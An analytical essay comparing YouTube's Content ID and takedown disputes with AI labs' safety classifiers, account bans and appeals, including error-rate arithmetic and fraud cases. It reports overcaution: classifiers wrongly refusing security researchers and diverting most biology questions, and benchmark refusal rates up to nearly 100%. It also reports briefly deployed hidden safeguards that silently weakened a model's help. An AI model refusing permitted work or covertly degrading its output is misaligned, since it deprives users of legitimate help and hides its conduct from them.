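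Legislatures can adopt private arrangements more directly. According to Tang, Article 17 of the EU's copyright directive requires platforms to make agreements with rightsholders and filter uploads. In the United States, a recent change removed every mention of "public policy" from the process for setting some streaming royalties. Tang objects that such laws protect the private rules from the democratic process that should have produced them.

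The evidence for these claims is uneven. Tang has one leaked contract and infers that the big record labels have terms at least as good, because they usually insist on matching the best deal a platform gives anyone comparable. The inference is reasonable for Facebook, but YouTube's contracts remain secret. The feedback effect on fair use is partly a prediction, although courts already count an available license against a fair use claim.

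Tang's remedies would leave private agreements in place. Platforms would have to be more open about them, Congress could make fair use a right that no contract can remove, and users could challenge the terms in court. Tang also acknowledges that private rules have sometimes been better. In 2007 several internet companies and large rightsholders published principles for user-made content, under which both sides were supposed to take fair use into account. Tang cites another scholar who says the principles fizzled out because the benefits were too weak to interest the internet companies.

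AI labs publish their usage policies, so the complaint about secrecy applies less to them, but their users have no more say in the rules than YouTube's do. Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, warned in a 2023 Brookings article against letting AI companies become "pseudo-governments", and renewed the argument in September 2026 in *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation*. Some conservatives object similarly to industry bodies such as FINRA. A 2025 Washington Examiner article arguing for abolishing them called them an "administrative state inside the administrative state" and said they use powers that belong in government.

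People who make the democratic argument mostly want a statute. In *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance*, Beier and MacCarthy (2026) call for rules that give a voice to civil society, creators, users and people affected by AI. The public seems to want government involved. According to a Lawfare article, 80% of US adults favor government rules on AI safety even if they slow progress. But the article cites this figure to support a supervised industry body, and public support for regulation does not settle whether a public agency should write every rule itself.

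### Punishment without a hearing

The US Constitution generally requires the government to give people notice and a fair hearing before it takes their property, and it makes censorship before publication very hard to justify. These limits mostly do not apply to private companies.

Facebook's music rules show what can happen when users don't get proper notice. Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, churches moved their services to Facebook Live, and some were muted because of the songs they played. Facebook said it could offer only general guidelines, such as using shorter clips and fewer full-length songs, because its licensing agreements were confidential. But a leaked contract set a specific limit, requiring Facebook to block any video with five or more nearly complete songs. Churches that knew this limit could have planned their services to stay under it.

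Content ID gives better notice, since YouTube tells Ana who made the claim and which song it concerns. Its weakness is that the label judges its own claim. Tang quotes Perel and Elkin-Koren, who liken removing a video before its uploader is heard to issuing a court order based only on the copyright owner's allegation. Content ID can even block a video before anyone has watched it.

In 2020 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, the digital rights group that helped Lessig, published a white paper on how Content ID leads people to give up lawful uses. The paper describes a circular problem in which creators are afraid to dispute a claim because the rightsholder may respond with a legal notice, which can bring a copyright strike. With enough strikes, they can lose their account and access to YouTube's enormous audience. They need that audience to attract sponsors and fan donations, because advertising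 alone does not pay enough. Advertising pays too little partly because Content ID gives some of the money to rightsholders through the claims that creators are afraid to dispute.

EFF interviewed three creators who make their work for YouTube. All three felt they had to be on the platform, made substantial creative decisions around Content ID, and gave up or lost money because of it. Three people chosen by an advocacy group cannot show how common this is, but their accounts point to a harm that YouTube's own figures would not include. If Ana expects a claim and cuts the 25 seconds of music before she uploads her review, YouTube records no claim and no dispute. Even a perfectly accurate matching system could have this effect, because it would correctly identify the song even though Ana's use is lawful.

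The same thing can happen with AI. After a few refusals, Dana, the hospital's security chief, may stop asking the model to help her test the hospital's software. The lab would then record fewer refusals, even though her hospital would be less safe.

EFF mainly wants lawmakers to stop pushing for broader and stricter filters. Others who care about rights could accept a private system with better procedures, since no court could hear 2.5 billion copyright claims a year. A company could publish its exact rules, explain its decisions and send disputes to someone with no stake in the outcome. YouTube already does a little of this for AI imitations of people's faces by reviewing those complaints itself. Courts would still matter when a company refuses to correct itself.

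### Harm that falls on other people

YouTube had more to fear from record labels' lawsuits than from reviewers like Ana, and the economic critics expect a similar pattern in AI. They think a lab will work hard to prevent failures that would embarrass it or drive away customers, and less hard to prevent harm to strangers who are unlikely to trace it back to the lab. Wheeler and Blair Levin warned in a 2024 piece for Brookings that without enforceable common standards there would be a "race to the bottom", in which some companies would cut corners for profit and the rest of society would suffer the consequences of their unsafe products.

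Finance has long experience with this problem, and Graham Steele (2026) draws lessons for AI regulation from financial crises in an essay for the Roosevelt Institute, a progressive think tank. He starts by asking who decides when and how AI models are deployed. He worries that a rushed answer will lock in a system that benefits a few established companies and their investors at the public's expense. He would give self-regulatory organizations a narrow role within a broader public framework led by democratic oversight.

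The 2008 financial crisis gives his argument some support. In 2004 the SEC set up a program that let the largest US investment banks volunteer for its supervision and use their own models to calculate how much capital they needed. By late September 2008, Lehman Brothers had gone bankrupt and Bear Stearns and Merrill Lynch had needed rescue. The SEC's chairman, Christopher Cox, closed the program and said that "voluntary regulation does not work". The case is strong evidence against letting companies choose whether to accept supervision, but weaker evidence about a body like FINRA, which brokers have to join.

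A company can also manage its own risks carefully and still miss a danger to everyone. Suppose ten banks use the same AI model to decide when to sell bonds. Each bank checks how much it would lose by selling its own holdings quickly and finds the loss tolerable. Then all ten follow the model and sell on the same morning, and the price collapses. None of the checks was wrong, but no bank had a reason to check what the other nine would do. INSEAD Knowledge, the business school's magazine, applies this lesson from finance to technology companies and concludes that self-regulation is necessary but insufficient.

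Better Markets (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter financial rules, sees this danger in banks' growing dependence on a few outside AI models. It also objects that federal guidance on managing the risks of banks' models excludes generative AI and AI agents, leaving banks with "no rulebook" for governing their riskiest and least understood systems. Better Markets wants regulators to end that exclusion and lawmakers to decide who is liable when an autonomous system causes harm.

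Companies can also influence what counts as harm. Gondwe (2026), in *Google's AI Governance Plan Draws the Boundaries of What Counts as Harm*, notes that Google proposed a new regulator for cyberattacks and biological threats but would leave most everyday AI to existing law. Existing law works best when an identifiable company has injured an identifiable person in a single act. Gondwe's counterexample is a local newspaper that loses readers and advertising income because chatbots summarize its reporting, even if no one copied an article. An industry-funded regulator for catastrophes would have no reason to consider the newspaper's losses.

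This criticism is fair, but it doesn't show that Google's division is wrong, because a regulator responsible for both biological weapons and local advertising might do neither job well. Gondwe argues more convincingly that someone other than Google should decide where the division falls.

Outside checks can have the same blind spots as a company's own. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that badly designed assessments may protect AI companies more than people. It cites a 2021 New York City law that required audits of AI hiring tools but apparently covered too little to change employers' practices much. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute adds that people outside the companies that build the models often have the expertise needed to prevent harm. For instance, an engineer can test whether a medical chatbot answers correctly,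 but a nurse is more likely to know that tired staff will paste in the wrong patient's records.

Gondwe credits Google with real expertise and its plan with several useful recommendations. He would accept an industry-backed regulator if representatives of the public interest held a majority on its board, the law required its funding, and the public could read summaries of its audits. He would also limit how easily officials could move between the regulator and the companies. This is fairly close to Thomas's version of a FINRA for AI, except that Thomas would give the labs' representatives a say in choosing the independent governors.

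### If the alternative is no rule for years

Supporters of private systems reply that critics are comparing them with a law that may never be passed. *Governing AI Without Agencies* gives several reasons to expect a long wait. Courts no longer have to defer to an agency's interpretation of an unclear statute, so companies can challenge an agency's rules more easily. Federal AI policy changes with each president, and the states are passing inconsistent laws. The article concludes that industry self-regulation will be one of the main ways the United States governs AI in the near term.

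Even if Congress created a public regulator tomorrow, it might also be unable to do the job. Legal Theory Blog's *Frazier on Whether a FINRA for AI Survives Constitutional Scrutiny* (2026) summarizes law professor Kevin Frazier's argument that existing government systems are not suited to detecting the dangers of advanced models or judging the labs' safeguards. Thomas adds in *Adapting Financial Regulation's Institutional Model for Frontier AI* that technology companies already have enormous influence over policy through private lobbying. A supervised industry body would at least bring that influence into a formal process open to outsiders.

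These are serious points, and some critics accept some of them. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Regulatory gaps and democratic oversight* agrees that self-regulation fills gaps left by government. The Federation of American Scientists describes voluntary frameworks as generally fast, flexible and widely adopted, but asks whether they will become the basis for statutes or remain "sandcastle policies".

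Other critics think urgency strengthens their case. Wilkins (2026) wrote *Fear Itself* in response to a week in September when an Anthropic researcher resigned, warning that AI could kill everyone. Days later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed voluntary measures to slow development, and the heads of rival companies endorsed the idea. Wilkins accepts that the risks are real but concludes that they call for public power and democratic oversight. She also suspects that a company can use safety as a "moat", because frightening risks make it easier to justify rules that keep competitors out.

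Critics also doubt that a stopgap will stay temporary. In criticizing an early version of California's SB 813, The Dispatch conceded that legal reform is slow but objected to a shortcut that would have left ordinary law as only a backstop. Better Markets expects unclear liability to lead to a bigger crisis, followed by a hurried overreaction from regulators. If so, waiting could give companies worse rules than they would get today. Lawmakers can reduce that risk by settling liability early, without first writing technical standards for every kind of model.

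FINRA, the finance model that many supporters want to copy, also depends on public power, so it is not proof that industry can govern itself. The libertarian Cato Institute (2026) describes the SEC as the "public backstop" behind FINRA. Congress had to strengthen the SEC's control over industry bodies like this in 1975, four decades after it first gave the agency a supervisory role.

The argument that the alternative to a private rule is no rule at all is also much stronger for AI than for copyright. When YouTube built Content ID, Congress had already passed a copyright law with a procedure for disputes, and the private system displaced it. For many dangers of advanced AI, there is no detailed public rule to displace, although negligence law already applies and California has begun to legislate. In those cases a lab's rule may be much better than nothing, and the democratic critics have no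 ready substitute. But Congress's slowness doesn't justify a company keeping its rules secret or letting one side of a dispute decide it. Facebook could have told the churches about the five-song rule without a new law, if the publishers had agreed.

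## How often the systems err and whether appeals correct them

The weight these objections deserve depends partly on how often the systems err and how often appeals correct the errors. YouTube publishes more about this than most companies, and its numbers look reassuring at first.

### Disputes on YouTube

In 2025 uploaders disputed 12,840,608 Content ID claims, or 0.51% of the total, according to TorrentFreak. They won 67.42% of those disputes. When a rightsholder rejected a dispute and the uploader appealed, the uploader won 75% of the time.

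Rightsholders dropped 67.42% of the disputed claims or let them lapse. These come to about 8.7 million claims, or 0.35% of the 2.5 billion they made. Successful appeals would raise that share a little, but it could not exceed the 0.51% of claims that uploaders disputed.

Content ID's true error rate could be much higher than 0.35%, the share of claims that were successfully disputed, because a wrong claim enters these statistics only if somebody disputes it. EFF made this objection to YouTube's figures for early 2021. Suppose, for illustration, that all 8.7 million successful disputes concerned wrong claims, and that only one in ten wrong claims was successfully disputed. There would then have been 87 million wrong claims, or 3.5% of the total. If only one in fifty was successfully disputed, the share would be 17%.

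The true figure could also be lower than 0.35%, because nobody rules on these disputes. YouTube's *Access for all, a balanced ecosystem, and powerful tools* counts a claim that expires after 30 unanswered days as a win for the uploader. A label might ignore a dispute over a correct claim because the video earns very little. Plagiarism Today's *7 Takeaways from YouTube’s Copyright Transparency Report* calls it "dubious" to treat a 30-day wait as a result in the uploader's favor, but it also takes the figures as evidence that rightsholders do not reject disputes automatically.

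Dispute rates also depend on what the uploader stands to lose. In 2025 uploaders contested 9.9% of the removals that rightsholders requested through YouTube's web form, almost 20 times the rate for Content ID claims. A removal takes down the video and gives the uploader a copyright strike. Most Content ID claims only redirect advertising money, so an uploader who never expected to earn anything from a wedding video has little reason to object. Wrong requests may well also be more common on the web form, which anyone can use.

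TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.2 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2024* reports that uploaders disputed 1.13% of the claims that rightsholders made by hand that year, compared with 0.54% of automated claims. People may make more mistakes than the software, or they may be handling harder cases.

The 75% success rate on appeal needs similar care, because a label that insists on its claim at that stage gives up its income from the video even if the claim is right. Still, rightsholders had already refused to release these claims once. They rejected about 4.2 million disputes in 2025, and some of the uploaders who gave up then would probably have won on appeal.

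### An audit with known answers

Researchers can avoid these problems by uploading videos whose correct treatment they already know. Bechtold, Arnorsson and Peukert did this in *Out of Tune?* with several thousand videos, which they kept private. According to the public abstract, Content ID claimed 45% of the videos it should have left alone and missed 45% of those it should have claimed.

These results are far worse than YouTube's dispute figures suggest. The 45% is the share of permitted test videos that received a claim, not the share of all claims that are wrong. That second share also depends on how many permitted and infringing videos people upload. Suppose people upload 10,000 videos that use songs without permission and 500 that use similar songs lawfully. At the audit's rates, Content ID would make 5,500 correct claims and 225 wrong ones, so about 4% of its claims would be wrong.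 If people instead uploaded 500 infringing videos and 10,000 lawful ones, it would make 275 correct claims and 4,500 wrong ones, so about 94% would be wrong.

The audit and YouTube's figures could therefore both be accurate. For example, if 4% of claims were wrong and uploaders disputed and won about one in eleven of those, YouTube's figure would still be 0.35%. Nobody has published the data needed to check this.

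Bechtold and colleagues attribute the wrong claims to copyright trolls, people who claim works they have no right to, and not to the matching software, which they call advanced. Content ID also failed to account for differences in copyright protection between countries, although a recording may be free to use in one country and protected in another. YouTube would have to check more carefully what its partners say they own and in which countries, because better matching would solve neither problem.

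Content ID was more likely to miss music from independent labels than from major ones, because the major labels used the system more effectively. The researchers attribute most of this gap to YouTube's rules on who may use Content ID.

A test like this works best on clear cases. Ana's review would be hard to include because nobody can be sure how a court would rule on her 25 seconds of music. The audit also covers only automated claims, since partners searching by hand would not find a private video.

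Earlier research mostly looked at takedown notices. Urban, Karaganis and Schofield (2016), in *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice*, examined a random sample from more than 108 million removal requests, most of them sent to Google's web search. About 4% of the requests targeted material that plainly did not match the work it allegedly infringed. Another 28% or so were of doubtful validity, for example because the material might have been fair use. Some of these doubtful requests may have been valid, so the error rate could be anywhere from roughly 4% to a third. Joanne Gray and Nicolas Suzor (2020), in *Playing with Machines*, compared removals across 76.7 million YouTube videos, using machine learning to sort them into categories. This method can show which kinds of video are removed most often, but not whether each removal was lawful.

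### False alarms in AI safeguards

An AI lab faces a harder statistical problem than YouTube because the conduct it most wants to stop is extremely rare. Suppose a lab's users hold 1,000,000 conversations in a day, and 10 of them are attempts to get seriously harmful help. A detector that catches 9 of those 10 and wrongly flags only 0.5% of the other conversations would produce about 5,000 false flags, so fewer than one flag in 500 would be correct. At five minutes per flag, a person would need more than 400 hours to check one day's flags.

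These numbers are invented, but any detector that looks for something so rare will have this problem. Whether 5,000 false alarms are too many depends on how the lab responds to them. Sending those conversations to a slightly weaker model will hardly hurt most users, but closing their accounts will punish thousands of innocent people a day.

The published rates are now lower than 0.5%. Anthropic's 2025 classifiers refused 0.38% of real customer traffic and added 23% to computing costs, which made them hard to use in practice. *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports that the 2026 version refuses 0.05%, which reduces refusals per million exchanges from 3,800 to 500. Some refusals are correct, but nearly all are false alarms if harmful requests are anywhere near as rare as in the example.

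A low average can also hide a high error rate for a small group. Suppose security researchers, such as a hospital employee who tests its software for flaws, send one request in 1,000 and receive all the wrong refusals. A wrong refusal rate of 0.05% across all traffic would then mean that the lab wrongly refuses half of their requests. OpenAI warns in *Cybersecurity checks* that its safeguards may occasionally flag legitimate security research, and expects them to affect "only a small portion of traffic". That phrase doesn't show what portion of security researchers' traffic is affected.

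Sometimes a lab accepts a high error rate on purpose. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, its classifiers diverted almost all biology questions to a less capable model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company knew this would frustrate legitimate users but judged that misuse could be catastrophic. Waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the model by weeks or months. The classifier also had a "safety margin", so it blocked some requests that resembled dangerous ones even though they were very likely harmless.

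In August, Anthropic retrained the classifier with more detailed descriptions of harmless uses, such as interpreting lab results. In its tests, this cut the number of diverted biology requests by about 85%. If people were asking much the same questions as before, most of the requests the old classifier diverted were safe to answer by Anthropic's own later standard. Anthropic did not give the absolute rate, so the drop could have been from 20 requests in every 1,000 to 3, or from 200 to 30. Fable 5 still diverted questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design, so professional biologists gained much less than students and patients.

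Outside testers ran into the original safeguards when they tried to measure how capable Fable 5 was. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* collects some of their results:

- On one index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, the safeguards diverted about 8% of tasks, mostly science questions.
- On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, Fable 5 refused about 35%.
- Another testing firm, Vals AI, reported a refusal rate of nearly 100% on biology and cybersecurity questions.

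Ordinary customers ask far fewer difficult science questions than these tests do, so they would have seen much lower rates.

The clearest measurement comes from comparing one model's scores under different safeguards. In September 2026, Anthropic released the same model as Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, each with different safeguards, and published both sets of scores. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) points out that Fable scored 5.1 points lower on Terminal-Bench, a test of work on a computer's command line. The cybersecurity safeguards caused the loss, although the tasks had nothing to do with cybersecurity. The gap measures how much useful work customers lose to false positives, which matters more to them than the false-positive rate itself.

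Users cannot contest an error they do not notice. At launch, Fable 5 had further safeguards against helping to develop rival advanced models, which would make it less effective without telling the user. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, quotes Anthropic's estimate that they would affect about 0.03% of traffic. Anthropic reversed the policy within 48 hours. In a statement reproduced by the programmer Simon Willison, it said that hidden safeguards could be narrower and produce very few false positives, but that choosing them had been "the wrong tradeoff". According to *Anthropic makes Fable 5's invisible safeguards visible after backlash*, the company expected the visible safeguards to produce more false positives at first, because people can probe a visible safeguard for weaknesses, so it has to be broader.

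The same statement says that people using Claude's apps can report a mistake by sending feedback, and that customers who reach the model through their own software can fill in an appeal form. That is more than most users of AI models can do about a single refusal, but Anthropic reviews the appeals itself and has not published how many succeed.

### Wrongful bans

Anthropic publishes figures on closed accounts in successive reports, including *Platform Security* (2025) and *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). A banned user can appeal by logging in and filling out a form, and the company's own Safeguards team reviews the case, according to Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals*.

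| | July–December 2024 | July–December 2025 | January–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts banned | 1.1 million | 1.45 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 36,000 | 52,000 | 398,000 |
| Successful appeals | 1,500 | 1,700 | 42,000 |
| Successful appeals as a share of appeals | 4.2% | 3.3% | 10.6% |
| Successful appeals as a share of bans | 0.14% | 0.12% | 0.37% |

In the first half of 2026, Anthropic banned almost eight times as many accounts as in the previous six months and reversed about 25 times as many bans. Reversals may have grown faster than bans because its detection became less accurate, its reviewers became more generous, or it started banning a different kind of account. The company bans people for breaking its usage policy, for other breaches of its terms and for opening accounts in countries it does not serve, but it does not report separate figures for each reason.

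The 0.37% in the last column is almost the same as YouTube's 0.35%, and it is no better as a measure of the error rate, because more than 96% of banned users did not appeal. Many of them may have been spammers who opened another account, while others may have been innocent people who did not think appealing was worth the trouble. If everyone who did not appeal deserved the ban, Anthropic wrongly banned about 42,000 accounts. If they were innocent as often as those who appealed, it wrongly banned about 1.2 million. Both estimates assume that Anthropic decided every appeal correctly.

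OpenAI also bans accounts. Its help page on deactivations lists the possible grounds but doesn't say how many bans were wrongful. In a post on the company's forum, *Caught in a False-Positive Wave?*, a customer describes an appeal that failed within seconds and suspects that no person read it. One unverified complaint is weak evidence, but OpenAI could answer it by publishing how long appeals take and how many a person reviews.

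### What outside reviewers find

The best evidence on whether companies judge their own mistakes fairly comes from the European Union. Its Digital Services Act (DSA) lets users challenge a platform's decision inside the company and then take the dispute to an independent body certified by a member state. The platform covers the cost and must engage with the body in good faith, but it does not have to accept the result.

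Platforms have reversed 30% of the 165 million decisions that users have appealed internally under the DSA, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). In the first half of 2025, platforms made 99% of their moderation decisions under their own terms rather than the law. Maynard, in *DSA appeals do they work*, calculates a reversal rate of 39.1% for the large platforms that reported outcomes, with TikTok at 46.2%. He calls this the closest thing the law provides to a self-assigned error rate. The rate covers only decisions that users contested, which were probably wrong more often than the rest.

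Independent reviewers disagree with the platforms even more often. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) covers more than 10,200 decisions the center made about six social media services between April 2025 and March 2026. In the 2,907 cases where the center could see the disputed material, it overturned the platform's decision 59% of the time. It disagreed with 52% of the platforms' decisions to remove something and 63% of their decisions to leave something up.

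The other 7,378 cases were default decisions, in which the center found for the user without a review because the platform had not supplied the material. Users won 88% of the time when these cases are included, but a default does not show whether the original decision was right. The lack of review is worst for suspended accounts. The center received more than 5,000 eligible disputes about suspensions and could review fewer than 150 of them. It overturned 35% of those, a much lower share than for individual posts.

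Selection also affects the 59% figure. Three civil society groups that monitor hate speech brought more than 1,000 of the reviewed disputes about material left online, and the center sided with them 68% of the time. Such groups know the platforms' rules and choose strong cases, so a random sample of posts that platforms had left up would surely produce a much lower rate.

Another certified body, User Rights in Berlin, reports even higher figures. Eder, Russo and colleagues write in *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement* that it found the platform's decision unjustified in 84.4% of concluded cases, and in 72.1% of those where it examined the substance. Eder and Russo work for User Rights, so they have an interest in showing that the system is useful, but they also report its limits. TikTok handled almost 90% of cases in line with the body's recommendations, while Meta, which owns Facebook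 and Instagram, did so in only about 13%. Fewer than 7% of the people who complained about Meta's platforms got what they wanted.

An outside review therefore corrects a mistake only if the platform hands over the material and then acts on the decision. At first, YouTube handed over no material. By its first report, Appeals Centre Europe had decided only 29 of 343 eligible YouTube disputes. YouTube replied that the center lacked the privacy safeguards needed to share users' data, according to Black Belt News Network. The two have since agreed on terms, and YouTube has begun sending material.

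Appeals Centre Europe would not help a European critic in Ana's position, because it does not accept copyright disputes. It also does not cover AI chatbots.

### The data that would settle the question

Companies could measure their errors without waiting for appeals. Maynard notes that the DSA already requires platforms to report the accuracy, precision and recall of their automated moderation. Accuracy is the share of all decisions that are correct, precision is the share of flags that are correct, and recall is the share of real breaches the system catches.

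It matters a great deal which of these measures a company publishes. The imaginary detector that caught 9 of 10 harmful conversations has an accuracy of 99.5% and a recall of 90%, but a precision of 0.18%. A detector that never flagged anything would catch no harmful conversations, yet its accuracy would be even higher, at 99.999%.

YouTube could have independent copyright lawyers review a random sample of Content ID claims without telling them which had been disputed. A sample of 1,000 could distinguish an error rate of 0.35% from one of 5%. If 5% of the sampled claims were wrong, the true rate would probably lie between about 3.6% and 6.4%. To find what Content ID misses, researchers could repeat the private-upload audit every year with a mix of videos that matches what people post. YouTube could also report how many disputes end because the rightsholder agreed with the uploader and how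 many end because the rightsholder never replied.

AI labs could measure false alarms in the same way, by having outsiders check a random sample of flagged conversations. They would also need to break the results down by profession or subject, because Dana's problems might not show up in an overall average. They could also publish the reasons for bans and review a random sample of the bans nobody appealed.

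Random sampling would not work for the dangerous requests that a lab misses. With 10 harmful conversations in every million, a sample of 10,000 would most likely contain none. Testers would instead have to send the system harmful requests, using methods the lab had not seen, and count how many got through. Checking real conversations also raises a privacy problem, because outsiders would have to read what people typed in confidence. Labs could first remove names and other identifying details, or ask some users for permission, although people with something to hide would probably refuse.

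## How people abuse the systems

Some wrong claims are deliberate. Bechtold and colleagues blamed copyright trolls for the ones they found in Content ID. Other people make false claims to silence a critic, hurt a competitor or extort money.

### Why a false accusation can pay

Under notice and takedown, a site removes the material first and may never find out whether the complaint was true. EFF (2020) argues that sites will take down virtually anything a notice identifies because the safe harbor gives them such strong reasons to comply.

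The profit from a false complaint depends on the effort it takes, what the accuser gains, the chance of being caught and the penalty. Suppose someone demands $150 to withdraw a false complaint, and one victim in five pays. Each complaint earns $30 on average for a few minutes' work. With a $25,000 penalty, a 0.12% chance of being caught would cancel the profit. If the only penalty is losing a free account, false complaints are profitable even when the platform catches most of the people who make them.

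Some people abuse these systems for reasons other than money. *A New Tactic for Copyright Trolls Emerges* (Trendacosta, 2026) describes copyright claims as a shortcut for institutions and public figures who want to remove true statements, parody or opinions they dislike.

### MediaMuv's stolen royalties

Webster Batista and Jose Teran set up a company, MediaMuv, to collect royalties on other people's music. They looked for Latin songs that nobody was yet monetizing on YouTube and claimed to own them. They claimed more than 50,000 songs and received about $23.4 million, or roughly $470 a song (U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Arizona, *MediaMuv L.L.C. Principal Guilty of Stealing Millions in Music Royalties*, 2023).

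MediaMuv used Content ID through another company that had access. TorrentFreak's *Man Pleads Guilty to $23m YouTube Content ID Scam* reports that the men used forged documents to deceive both that company and YouTube. The fraud lasted almost four years.

A grand jury indicted Teran and Batista in November 2021 on 30 counts, including wire fraud, money laundering and identity theft. Both pleaded guilty to some of the charges. In 2023 a federal court sentenced Teran to 70 months in prison and Batista to 46, and they forfeited bank accounts, houses and cars. About 800 artists came forward, and the court ordered the men to repay $3,365,352.85, according to TorrentFreak's *YouTube Copyright ID Scammers Must Pay Artists $3.3m Restitution*. That is about a seventh of what they took. Some of the artists who didn't come forward may never have learned that someone else was collecting their royalties.

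The fraud worked best against musicians who were not using Content ID. If a label had already registered the songs, a second claim of ownership would probably have raised an alarm.

### Brady's extortion

YouTube's *Complaint for Violation of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act* (2019) alleges that in January 2019 Christopher Brady, of Omaha, used several false names to send takedown notices against two Minecraft video creators. YouTube removed two videos from each and gave both channels copyright strikes. Brady then offered to withdraw the notices against one of them, ObbyRaidz, for $150 through PayPal or $75 in bitcoin. He threatened a third strike, which could close the channel, if ObbyRaidz didn't pay. He asked the other creator, Kenzo, for $300, or $200 in bitcoin.

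YouTube discovered the scheme only because the two creators talked about it publicly. It then restored the videos and removed the strikes. That summer Brady sent four more notices against another creator, with whom he seemed to be arguing online. The creator replied with a counter-notice, which disclosed his address to Brady. Six days later, the creator said he had been the victim of "swatting", a false emergency call meant to send armed police to someone's home. YouTube suspected Brady, but the case ended before a court decided whether he was responsible.

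YouTube traced at least 15 online identities to Brady and sued him in August 2019. In October he settled for $25,000, apologized and admitted sending dozens of false notices, according to EFF (2019). YouTube said it would donate the money. ObbyRaidz could hardly have paid for a similar investigation to avoid losing $150.

### Forged notices in Bungie's name

Nicholas Minor abused YouTube's takedown system out of anger. Bungie, which makes the game Destiny 2, lets fans post videos that use its footage and music if they follow its rules. It had YouTube remove a video that Minor had posted eight years earlier. The U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington's *Order Granting Summary Judgment* (2024) recounts that he thought the takedown notice was fraudulent and could get no information from YouTube. He then created email accounts to pose as a Bungie employee and sent YouTube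 96 takedown requests, some of them against Bungie's own channel. He said he wanted to draw attention to how opaque the process was.

YouTube removed the videos, and many fans blamed Bungie. According to The Game Post's *Bungie Wins Legal Battle Against Destiny 2 YouTuber*, Bungie had to subpoena Google for account data and match internet addresses across several accounts to identify the sender. Minor also made mistakes. One forged notice targeted his own channel, and TorrentFreak (2022) reports that he answered it with a counter-notice containing his real name.

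Minor admitted sending the notices and did not oppose Bungie's motion for judgment. Bungie and Minor agreed on damages of $8.1 million, or $150,000 for each of 54 works, and a worldwide injunction against doing it again (TorrentFreak's *$8.1m Damages Agreed By YouTuber & Bungie For 96 Bogus DMCA Notices*). Because Minor agreed to this sum, it is a poor guide to what another victim could win in a contested case.

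### Open and restricted access

Many people falsely claim ownership when they request removals through YouTube's open web form. TorrentFreak reports that in 2025 YouTube's reviewers judged more than 6% of these requests likely to be false, more than ten times the rate in its other removal tools. Uploaders filed about 267,000 counter-notices, equal to 9.9% of web form removals, which implies about 2.7 million removals and at least 160,000 likely false requests. The rate of likely false requests was higher in the first half of 2021, at 8.6%, according to TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processes 4 Million Content ID Claims Per Day, Transparency Report Reveals*.

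These figures count only the lies that YouTube caught. Brady's first notices would have looked like valid requests until his victims spoke up. The comparison also leaves out Content ID claims, the kind MediaMuv made.

YouTube describes four common types of abuser. Impersonators pretend to be someone else, often a celebrity or a large company. "Reputation managers" try to remove criticism, competitors attack each other's videos, and "backdaters" pretend to have made a video before its real creator did. YouTube closes tens of thousands of accounts a year for trying to abuse its copyright tools.

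Restricting access reduces this kind of fraud, but it leaves small creators with weaker tools than large companies have. It also makes each successful fraud more valuable. Brady had to threaten his victims one at a time for a few hundred dollars, whereas MediaMuv got into a restricted system and collected millions automatically.

YouTube is also stricter with uploaders who contest a removal than with people who request one. In the second half of 2023, it granted 86% of the removals requested through the web form but forwarded only 21% of counter-notices to the claimant. Many counter-notices deserve to fail, such as those that say only that the uploader credited the owner. But YouTube can also reject a valid counter-notice because the uploader explained it badly, and grant a false removal request because the form was filled in well.

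### Why the legal penalty rarely bites

Brady and Minor both faced claims under section 512(f), the part of the Copyright Act that penalizes knowing misrepresentations. It is hard to prove what the sender knew.

The leading case began in 2007, when Stephanie Lenz posted a 29-second video of her young children dancing in the kitchen to a Prince song. Universal, which managed Prince's rights, included it in a takedown notice covering more than 200 videos. The employee who chose the videos looked for ones that focused on a Prince song, and his guidelines did not mention fair use. Eight years after Lenz sued, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit held in *Lenz v. Universal Music* (2015) that copyright holders must consider fair use before sending a takedown notice. But a sender who honestly believes that the use is unlawful is not liable, even if the belief is wrong. The court also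 let Lenz seek nominal damages without proving a financial loss, but few people would go through such a long lawsuit for so little money.

Bungie won easily because Minor confessed. A 2025 trial between two YouTube creators shows how much proof a 512(f) claim takes without a confession. The defendant had sent twelve notices and later said in a video that she would "strike" anyone who used any amount of her footage. In its *Order & Opinion*, the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York still found the evidence "just short" of proving that she had ignored fair use, partly because her search history showed that she had read about it. The law professor Eric Goldman (2026) writes in *It Takes a Lot for 512(f) Claims to Survive* that such claims rarely get past an early motion to dismiss.

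The knowledge test also protects people who let software make their accusations and never look at the results. One judge in *Lenz* would have closed this gap by ruling that senders knowingly misrepresent the facts if they know they have not found out whether their accusation is true, but the majority did not go that far.

Section 512(f) is even harder to use against false Content ID claims. It covers misrepresentations made "under this section", meaning in section 512 notices and counter-notices. A Content ID claim is neither, so a false claimant who collects the advertising money and gives up on appeal may never send anything that the law covers. Courts have read the section narrowly in similar situations. In a case brought by the company Yout, a court held that it does not cover takedowns based on the separate ban on breaking copy protection (Goldman, in *Anti-Circumvention Takedowns Aren’t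 Covered by 512(f)*). The prosecutors who convicted MediaMuv's founders instead used fraud and money laundering laws, which carry prison sentences, but prosecutors are unlikely to pursue a $40 claim.

### AI makes accusations cheaper

Accusing people was already easy, and AI has made it easier. Automattic, which runs the blogging service WordPress.com, received 838 unusable reports from one company, Enforcity, in the second half of 2025. Automattic's *Transparency Report Update* (2026) describes AI-written notices about material that did not exist on its sites. Enforcity kept sending them after Automattic had repeatedly explained this. Automattic suspects that some customers pay such companies for each report, valid or not.

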